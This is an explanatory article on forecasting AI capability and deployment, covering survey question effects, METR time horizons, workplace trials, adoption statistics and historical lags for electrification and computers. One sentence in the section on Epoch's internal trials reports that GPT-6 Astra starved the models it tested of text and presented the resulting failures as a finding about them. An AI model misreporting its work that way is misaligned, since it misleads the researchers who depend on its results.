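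People who quote the survey rarely mention any of this. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles citing the 2023 results. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and thirteen gave neither. He proposed pooling the two sets of answers with equal weight, which, together with his other changes to the method, gives a 50% date of 2073. A single figure stops writers from choosing whichever date suits them, but a reader who sees only 2073 cannot tell that changing the question's wording moves the answer by decades.

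### Asking for a year or for a probability

Question wording also has a smaller effect on all the dates. Half the respondents got fixed-probability questions, which ask for the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half got fixed-year questions, which ask for the chance of the milestone happening within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. A person with settled beliefs would give points on the same probability curve in either format.

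In the 2023 survey, fixed-probability respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while fixed-year respondents put it 34 years away. The inconsistency is more direct in the 2016 survey, where people asked for the 50% date gave a median of 40 years, but people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The survey teams found no clear guidance on which format produces better forecasts, so they combined the two, and the 2023 survey's published date of 2047 falls between the two answers.

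The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears within each question format, so this effect cannot explain it. Among fixed-probability respondents in 2023, the median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among fixed-year respondents, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. But the effect could produce a spurious 17-year lag between two separate surveys if one asked about capability by fixed probability and the other asked about use by fixed year.

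### Newer surveys

All these dates are researchers' estimates from 2023. The HLMI date had moved by 13 years in the previous fourteen months, so it may have moved a lot since. In October 2025 Grace wrote that she had run a fourth survey in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon".

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, with separate questions about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One capability question was about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar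 quarter. On adoption, the median expert expected 15% of adults to use AI for companionship every day in 2030, up from 6%.

Separate questions about programming and companionship let a reader see that the panel's forecast for programming was much too late without concluding that its forecast for companionship was wrong. But because the two questions concern different activities, the difference between their dates is not a deployment lag.

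The Forecasting Research Institute's panel asked respondents what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match for AI progress. The institute reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that these are different quantities, since a respondent could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and therefore that most would not. The institute then changed the report's language to match the question, according to an update posted under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

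Researchers can also separate the stages by specifying a capability and asking what would follow from it. METR (2025) and the same institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, about acceleration and social effects in several hypothetical scenarios. Because the scenarios assume the capability exists, disagreement about when it will arrive should affect the answers less. METR called the survey a pilot, and 18 people are too few to represent any profession. A larger survey of economists and AI experts followed in 2026, and a later section compares its results with company forecasts.

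### Checks for a gap between two survey dates

1. Read both questions in full, including any instructions that came earlier. Only a gap between a question about what AI could do and one about what people will do with it can be an expected deployment lag.
2. Compare the definitions, not the labels. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), use "HLMI" for both human-level and high-level machine intelligence. An earlier survey needed only a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than every task.
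3. Ask whether the order of the dates is possible. If one milestone implies the other, the implied one cannot come later, and an answer that puts it later points to the wording.
4. Find out whether the same people gave both dates. One person's two answers can show a believed lag, whereas a difference between two groups may come from what each group read.
5. Check the assumptions, the preceding questions and the answer format. If they differ, look for raw medians from respondents who got the same format.
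6. Compare the gap at 10%, 50% and 90%, and see whether respondents were asked about years that far ahead. A large gap that depends on a fitted curve is weak evidence of anyone's beliefs.
7. Read the respondents' reasons, if the survey collected them. People who expect slow adoption should mention things like cost, regulation or customers' reluctance, and people who doubt the technology should mention what machines cannot do.

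## Measuring how far AI has got at each stage

Surveys record what researchers expect. To check a forecast against events so far, a reader needs a measurement of the stage that the forecast dates. The latest readings look very different from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Measure | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability arrival, in tests | Length of software task, in skilled human time, that a public model completes half the time | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
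| Capability arrival, on one employer's real tasks | Tasks that a model does to the standard expected of staff | None of those tested (November 2026) |
| Internal use | Share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish without human help | 46% (October 2026) |
| Release | Launch date of a product | Public, so it needs no estimate |
| Adoption | Share of firms using AI | 69% in four countries (winter 2025–26); 32% in the UK (October 2026) |
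| Depth of use | Executives' own use of AI | 1.5 hours a week (winter 2025–26) |
| Economic impact | Effect on US productivity growth | Small (mid-2026) |

### The length of task that AI can finish

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR measures task length by how long human experts take, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean the agent works for 27 hours.

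METR runs each agent on many software tasks and fits a curve that links its chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)<sup>k</sup>)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose H is 27 hours and k is 1, an invented value. The agent then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6 hours 45 minutes, 90% of the time on three-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. An accountant who wants to file returns unread needs something like the last figure.

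*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November measurement of AI time horizons. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days.

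The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR's original method treats the human time for each task as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that no human finished, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the new set are estimates.

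Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the trend line assumes that the difficulty of later doublings stays the same.

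The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) put horizons for using a computer visually, by clicking through windows and menus, at 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures in February 2026, though they were growing at about the same rate. A five-hour horizon for software could mean a three-minute horizon for this kind of work. Models have since got better at it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the measures showing acceleration were mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models more easily because answers can be checked automatically.

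METR's published time horizons cover only public models. If a developer has a stronger model in house, its capabilities arrived before METR could record them, so a METR reading gives the latest date a capability could have arrived.

### From a test score to usable work

In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a benchmark meant to be closer to the work people do in ordinary jobs. Models produce documents, spreadsheets and other work for 44 occupations, and experienced people from each occupation compare the results with a professional's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI reported that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on these tasks, yet AI's effects on the economy were still muted.

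Epoch AI's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks they can run and grade quickly, so they choose clean, self-contained ones. In a real job, much of the work is finding out what the task is and where the information is, as the tax firms learned when their agents could not see old emails. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval's designers were wrong to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few valuable ones. Their own rival benchmark leaves out government and real estate, which suits someone tracking the best models but not someone who wants to know about the whole economy.

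In a February trial at Epoch AI, senior researcher Anson Ho gave AI models three tasks from the staff's own work. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive economic model as a working website, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but even after two rounds of comments, Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of an article into a newsletter but made up the footnotes.

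By October the trial had grown into a regular set of tasks, which staff graded by the standards they apply to colleagues. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They do not take this to mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and an employer would reject or send back every result. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about those models.

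*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. That result is a little too harsh, because Epoch AI had already dropped a chart-making task, which it now partly automates, that Fable 5.1 could usually do on the first try. If testers remove each task once a model can do it, only tasks that models fail will remain.

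METR has found the same weakness in work that calls for judgment. Its staff had models design AI evaluations for possible use in its own research, and Faisal reports that none of the evaluations was good enough to use. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

### Use inside the AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents, and few other public sources measure internal use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training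 runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data and similar data from Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, METR-based estimates are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. He derived those METR-based estimates from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. Some of the delegated tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

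A rougher check is to put OpenAI's figures into the formula above, again with k = 1, treating the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks. Both groups imply a 50% horizon of about 0.9 hours in March. By October, the first implies about 2.6 hours and the second about 3.2. The horizon on real tasks was therefore about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, which supports Naam's estimate of the gap. But the real-task horizon doubled every four to five months, not much slower than METR's. Naam finds much slower growth, using a stricter reliability standard and a shorter period, June to October. If real-task horizons keep doubling at this pace, a tenfold gap amounts to a delay of 12 to 16 months.

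Other developers have published less. Naam complains that when METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were speeding up AI research, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

### Why adoption figures disagree

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. A UK government survey of October 2026 put the share of British firms at 32%, up from 16%. No one attributes the gap between the two surveys to firms giving up AI. *Firm Data on AI* notes that estimates in recent studies differ by more than a factor of ten.

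Much of the spread comes from what researchers count. Suppose an economy has one company of 910 people and nine companies of 10 people each. Only the big company uses AI, and 100 of its staff use it, 20 of them every day.

- 10% of firms use AI.
- 91% of workers are at a firm that uses AI, which is the figure researchers get if they weight firms by size.
- 10% of workers use AI.
- 2% of workers use it daily.

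All four are correct, and any of them could be reported as "AI adoption". Most firms in a real economy are tiny, so a survey that counts every firm equally gives a lower figure than one that weights firms by employment or mostly reaches larger firms. Larger firms were more likely to use AI in the four-country survey too.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey used to ask firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A plumber whose office manager drafts letters with a chatbot could reasonably answer no. When the Bureau changed the question in late 2025 to cover any business function, the share reporting AI use rose from roughly 10% to roughly 17%. A finance director answering for a firm may also not know that half the sales team uses a chatbot on their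 phones.

Comparing a survey with its own earlier rounds is therefore safer than comparing it with another survey, provided the question has not changed. The rise from 16% to 32% in the British figures is better evidence of the speed of adoption than the gap between 32% and 69%.

### How much of the work AI does

The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week. This average covers only executives, whose work may suit AI better or worse than their employees' work does.

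In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers about particular tasks. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published the results in August. The survey identifies each worker's occupation and shows them the ten most important tasks in that occupation. Workers tick the tasks they regularly do, then the ones for which they used generative AI. The adoption rate for a task is the share of workers doing it who used AI for it.

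Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but for most of those tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use AI. Two people with nearly the same job often differ in their use of it. The share of workers who use AI for a task is only a partial measure of depth, because someone who once asked a chatbot about a report counts the same as someone who has it draft every report.

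Economists have also tried to predict AI use from capability by scoring how much AI could affect each task. These scores explain 7% to 44% of the variation in use across tasks, depending on the score. People use AI less for clerical work than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules and workers' modest technical skills. Use is higher than predicted in jobs where people decide for themselves how to work.

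*Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, directly compares ratings of which tasks language models could in theory speed up with records of work people did with Claude. In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were rated as ones models could speed up, and the records covered 33%. The gap is a rough measure of undeployed capability, because the ratings are judgments about whether a model could save time on a task, not tests of whether it does the task well, and the records leave out other companies' models.

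Bick and colleagues give another reason for caution about chat records. Classifiers usually don't have the user's occupation, so they tend to assign chats to generic tasks. When a lawyer tidies up a contract, for example, the work is legal drafting but the chat looks like editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. The records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also differ from one another, with correlations below 0.4.

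### Trials in real workplaces

Researchers have run randomized trials to learn whether AI saves time when people use it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three trials in which companies gave an AI coding assistant to some of their developers but not others. Across nearly 5,000 developers, those with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, although the estimate was imprecise.

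METR's 2025 trial, however, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* lists the slowdown beside METR's exponential trend. Both can be true, since the trend measures what an agent can finish alone on test problems, while the trial measured how AI affects skilled people's speed in code they already understand. The trial also casts doubt on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

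The slowdown has probably not lasted. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers declined to take part or withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most. They had become unwilling to work without it, and this makes such trials harder to run as depth of use grows.

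Even a solid gain on one task may not raise a firm's output. If a team's programmers go from writing 15 product changes a week to 20 with AI, but the senior engineers can review only 15, the firm ships as much as before and unreviewed changes pile up. Ho expects a similar limit in his own job, where he would still have to ask good follow-ups during the recording even if AI wrote good podcast questions. Output may also stay the same because the firm has no customers for more, or because staff use the time saved to go home earlier.

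*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial with more than 7,000 office workers at 66 firms. Workers who used the AI tool spent about two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in how many tasks the workers did, or which ones. The tool helped the workers, but its benefits would not have appeared in statistics on their firms' output.

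### From workers to national productivity

These measurements can go into one rough calculation of AI's effect on output per hour:

gain = s × h × r / (1 − r) × u

Here s is the share of workers who use AI, and h is the share of their hours they spend using it. r is the fraction by which AI cuts the time a piece of work takes, and u is the share of the saved time that goes into equally valuable paid work.

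Suppose that half of all workers use AI, each for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, like the executives. Then s is 0.5, h is 0.0375, and AI is in use for about 1.9% of all working hours. Suppose also that AI cuts the time tasks take by a third, as in the tax pilot. Work that now takes 1.5 hours would have taken 2.25, so each user saves 0.75 hours a week, which averages 0.94% of working time across all workers. If half of that goes into more paid work, national productivity rises by 0.47%. Spread over three years, this adds about 0.16 percentage points to annual growth.

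The first number, the share of workers who use AI, is the one that appears in headlines. But if every worker used AI the way current users do, the gain would only double, to 0.94%. If half of workers used it for 20% of their hours, the gain would be 2.5%. The gain also depends on the time saved, r, which is negative when AI slows people down, as it did for METR's developers in 2025.

The formula leaves out new products, faster research and work that AI does with no person involved. An agent that runs overnight adds output without adding to anyone's hours of use. As firms use AI this way more often, surveys of how long workers use AI will capture less of its effect.

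### Measured effects on the economy

In the four-country survey, more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee. These answers are consistent with the calculated gain of half a percent, because few executives could distinguish a gain that small from everything else that affects sales. "No impact" may therefore often mean an impact too small to notice. The same executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

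National statistics look similar. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the effects on productivity growth and the labour market appear small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. They also note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which would be enough to explain a small total effect.

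AI companies' revenues and spending on data centres are already visible in the statistics, and demand for memory chips and other equipment has pushed up some prices enough to raise headline inflation. Most of this comes from building AI rather than using it. A data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, even if nobody ever uses it. Construction spending alone could therefore meet a milestone that requires only "a visible effect on GDP", before deployment had made anyone more productive.

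The dates of these measurements also make the lag look longer than it is. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, and the last executives answered in January. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grew almost sevenfold between January and November. Comparing November's models with the executives' answers from January therefore mistakes a ten-month reporting delay for slow deployment.

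## Estimating the lag from earlier technologies

To turn a capability date into a deployment date, a forecaster needs an estimate of the deployment lag. One way to get it is to look at how long earlier technologies took:

1. Choose comparable technologies. Electricity and computers are the usual choices because, like AI, they are general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions.
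2. Fix the start and end events. The clock might start at an invention, a first sale or the first cheap version. It might stop when half of firms use the technology or when productivity rises.
3. Read off the number of years between the two events.
4. Adjust for differences between the old technology and AI.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, then 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. Productivity growth took just as long to pick up. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity (TFP) in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and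 1929.

Part of the reason is how steam factories distributed power. A single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly put one where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, in an arrangement called group drive, each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But Devine notes that energy was usually only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so this lowered total costs by less than 1%.

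The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes where the shafts had been, and build lighter, single-storey buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

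Some owners knew this in 1901, but most waited until the 1920s. The best-known explanation is from the economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". In a passage that *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, he blames the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". For example, with invented numbers, if a steam factory costs $90,000 to build and an electric one costs $100,000 but saves $8,000 a year, someone building a first factory recovers the extra $10,000 in 15 months. Someone who already owns a working steam factory has to spend the full $100,000, which takes twelve and a half years to recover. Electricity from utilities also didn't become much cheaper until between 1914 and 1917.

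Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, tested this account with records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Mills that electrified raised their TFP by 9% relative to mills that did not. Extra machinery and power explained little of the gain, so Damron credits reorganisation. Fully electric mills also produced more per worker than mills that kept some steam or water power, although better-run mills may have been more likely to electrify fully. Mills with water power, whose owners had already paid for dams and wheels, were slower to switch than mills with steam.

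A 9% gain is small compared with the 76% rise in manufacturing TFP in the 1920s. David and Wright name a second cause, the end of mass immigration from Europe, which made labour 50% to 70% more expensive relative to other prices and pushed firms to use it better. In growth-accounting studies cited by Damron, electrification accounts for between a quarter and a half of the decade's TFP growth. Electricity therefore only partly explains the lag of roughly 36 years between the first factory motor and the surge in TFP. With cheaper labour, the surge might have been smaller or come later.

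### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) reports that US TFP growth averaged 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966 but only 0.04% from 1966 to 1989. He sorts economists' explanations into three kinds: the statistics missed the gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the gains were real but required a long and costly reorganisation. David holds the third view, though he thinks poor measurement made the slowdown look worse.

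His account of the personal computer resembles the story of the first factory motors. In the 1970s, firms could buy machines built for a single job, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. General-purpose personal computers replaced these in the 1980s, and firms handed them out without changing how groups worked together. Staff used many of the new computers mainly to emulate the simple terminals that had connected them to the company's mainframe. Owning a computer could cost ten times its purchase price, and writing a letter now also involved style sheets, backups and troubleshooting.

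US labour productivity growth picked up from about 1997. In early 2000, David wrote that the consensus among optimistic academic economists was to wait and see, because the rise might be temporary.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an accounting firm with 100 staff prepares 10,000 tax returns a year. It buys an AI system, and ten of its staff spend a year reorganising files and writing new procedures. The firm still has 100 staff but prepares only 9,000 returns, so statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity. They do not count the new procedures as output, even though the firm thought them worth ten salaries. The next year all 100 staff work on tax returns and prepare 12,000. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because part of the rise is the return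 on an investment that the statistics left out.

Measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this effect and estimates the unmeasured investment accompanying computer hardware and software. Counting that investment puts US TFP 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The 2018 working paper gives a gap of 11.3% at the end of 2004. The widening gap means official figures were still understating growth, by about 0.3 percentage points a year, more than four decades after the first personal computers. A milestone based on official productivity statistics can therefore have a much later date than the change it is meant to detect.

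The J-curve alone cannot explain away weak results from AI, because productivity also falls when a firm spends money on AI and gets nothing for it. Telling the two cases apart requires finding out whether firms are redesigning their work.

### Firms that have bought AI and kept their old ways of working

In 2026, 89% of organisations used AI somewhere, but only one in four had reorganised its work to take advantage of it, and only 6% of firms got 5% or more of their profits from it, according to the Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*. A technology company commissioned the research, which combines existing studies with interviews.

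One of its examples shows why reorganisation matters. Developers with AI tools write more than three times as much code but release only 30% more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it. These figures are consistent if writing code was about a third of the work. Tripling the speed of that third cuts the total time to seven-ninths, which allows about 29% more releases. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 50%. To gain more, a firm has to change the other two-thirds of the process, much as factory owners had to change more than the engine.

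*AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports similar accounts from executives. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had achieved. Brian Elliott, who works at a workplace consulting firm, said that individuals report gains but companies see no results. Anthropic listed organisations' "natural resistance to change" as an obstacle to its growth when it filed to go public.

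Consultants who sell reorganisation have an incentive to blame firms' weak results on a lack of it. The results could also mean that the systems are not yet good enough, as Epoch AI's trials on its own work suggest. A study like Damron's, comparing firms that redesigned their work with similar firms that only bought the tools, would help decide between these explanations.

### The S-shaped curve

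To estimate a lag from adoption figures, researchers often fit an S-shaped curve. A few users adopt first, most follow over a shorter period, and the last take a long time. Zvi Griliches used such curves in 1957 for the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give the logistic formula, which in slightly different notation is

A(t) = K / (1 + e<sup>−r(t − m)</sup>)

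Here A(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted by year t, K is the share who will eventually adopt, and m is the year when adoption reaches half of K. The growth rate is r. While adoption is still low, an r of 0.2 means that it grows by about 20% a year.

Adoption reaches 10% of its final level when the exponential term equals 9, which happens ln 9 / r years before m. It reaches 90% when the term equals 1/9, which happens ln 9 / r years after m. The time between the two is

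2 ln 9 / r ≈ 4.4 / r

At an r of 0.2, going from 10% to 90% takes 22 years.

Two observations are enough to estimate r, if K is known. With p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> as the shares of K reached in years t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub>,

r = [ln(p<sub>2</sub> / (1 − p<sub>2</sub>)) − ln(p<sub>1</sub> / (1 − p<sub>1</sub>))] / (t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>)

Devine's figures for factory power, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929, give an r of about 0.12 if K is 100%. The rise from 10% to 90% would then take 37 years, with a midpoint in 1918. This is consistent with David and Wright, who put the electric share at just over 50% in 1919. In Damron's cotton mills, the share using electricity went from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926, which gives an r of about 0.22 and a rise from 10% to 90% in 20 years. The two estimates differ partly because Damron counted a mill as electric if it used any electricity,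 which is adoption, while Devine's figures measure how much of the machinery ran on it, which is closer to depth of use.

The curve is less reliable for forecasting than for describing the past. The curve fitted to Devine's figures gives an electric share of about 9% in 1899, but the true share was below 5%. Early in a technology's spread, K is also a guess, because the same few points can fit a curve that levels off at 30% of firms or at 100%. The formula also describes only adoption. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once the measure includes how intensively people use them.

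### Average lags across countries

A forecaster may prefer an average across many technologies to one or two famous cases. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

Comin and Hobijn's figure is the average time a technology takes to arrive in a country, even if few people there use it yet, rather than the time it takes to become common. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) treats the intensity of use as a separate quantity. The average also covers poor countries, where technologies tend to arrive late. For steam and motor ships, the estimated lag was about 25 years in the United States, but it took about a century for half of the countries to adopt them.

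Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Their results for seven of the technologies show how much the lags vary:

| Technology | Start of the clock | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954, silicon cell at Bell Labs | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973, General Motors prototype | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
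| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001, public launch in Japan | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009, commercial launch in Norway | 2 |

Newer technologies have generally had shorter lags between invention and arrival. In a 2008 version of Comin and Hobijn's paper, a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag 4.3 years shorter on average. They remarked that this trend "cannot go on forever". If the lag kept shrinking at that rate from the 14 years for personal computers, it would reach zero for a technology invented in about 2006. Fink and colleagues instead fitted a percentage decline, with the lag shrinking by about 1.1% for each later year of invention. If that decline continued, a technology invented in 2028 would have a lag of about eight years.

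### Failed technologies and primitive beginnings

These averages cover only technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues chose ones that are "widely adopted across both rich and poor economies", which excludes schemes like Hyperloop. The averages therefore give the lag for a technology that does spread, and a forecaster has to estimate separately whether it will spread.

This selection also exaggerates the trend towards shorter lags, because recent technologies can be in the sample only if they spread quickly. The data on 4G end in 2023, 14 years after its launch. Another technology launched in 2009 that will take 40 years to reach most countries cannot be in the sample yet.

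Another objection is that many start dates mark versions too primitive to be useful. The motors of 1883 usually had less than one horsepower, and the first reliable and efficient ones above that size came in 1885. Bell Labs' solar cell was decades away from competing with coal. Measuring from these dates counts years of engineering as slow adoption. If "AI that can do an accountant's job" means a finished system, a lag measured this way overstates the delay to expect after it arrives.

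The start dates are also inconsistent. Fink and colleagues count from a commercial launch for 4G but from a prototype for electric cars, so part of the difference between 2 years and 37 is the time needed to turn a prototype into a product.

### From a 2028 capability to a deployment date

Suppose a forecaster expects AI that can do an office worker's job in 2028 and wants to know when it will do half of all office work. Electricity's closest equivalent is the point at which it supplied half of factory power, in about 1919. The answer depends on which event in the history of electricity corresponds to 2028:

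| Event matched to 2028 | Year | Years until 1919 | Implied date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First motor in a factory | 1883 | 36 | 2064 |
| First reliable motors above one horsepower | 1885 | 34 | 2062 |
| Just under 5% of factory power is electric | 1899 | 20 | 2048 |
| Electricity from utilities becomes much cheaper | 1914–17 | 2–5 | 2030–33 |

The technology and the end event are the same in every row, but the dates are up to 34 years apart. The choice of row depends on what the 2028 system is like. If it costs $1,000 an hour and needs engineers on hand, the first row is the closest match. If it is cheap, reliable and arrives as an update to software that firms already use, a later row fits better. But by 1914 manufacturers had three decades of experience with motors, and many had built factories around them. Using the last row therefore means assuming that firms will have done much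 of their reorganising by 2028, which seems unlikely given that only one in four had changed how they work by 2026.

Current AI use provides another check on the 1899 row. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for under 4% of a 40-hour week in the winter of 2025–26, which is close to electricity's share of factory power in 1899. Counting 20 years from 2026 gives 2046, close to the 2048 in the table. The comparison is rough because an hour spent using AI is not the same as an hour of work done by it.

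Choosing a different technology or end event changes the range again. If the end event is a visible rise in national productivity, the personal computer's lag of 24 years, from 1973 to 1997, suggests a date of 2052. Fink and colleagues' percentage trend gives 2036, but only for the technology's arrival in an average country.

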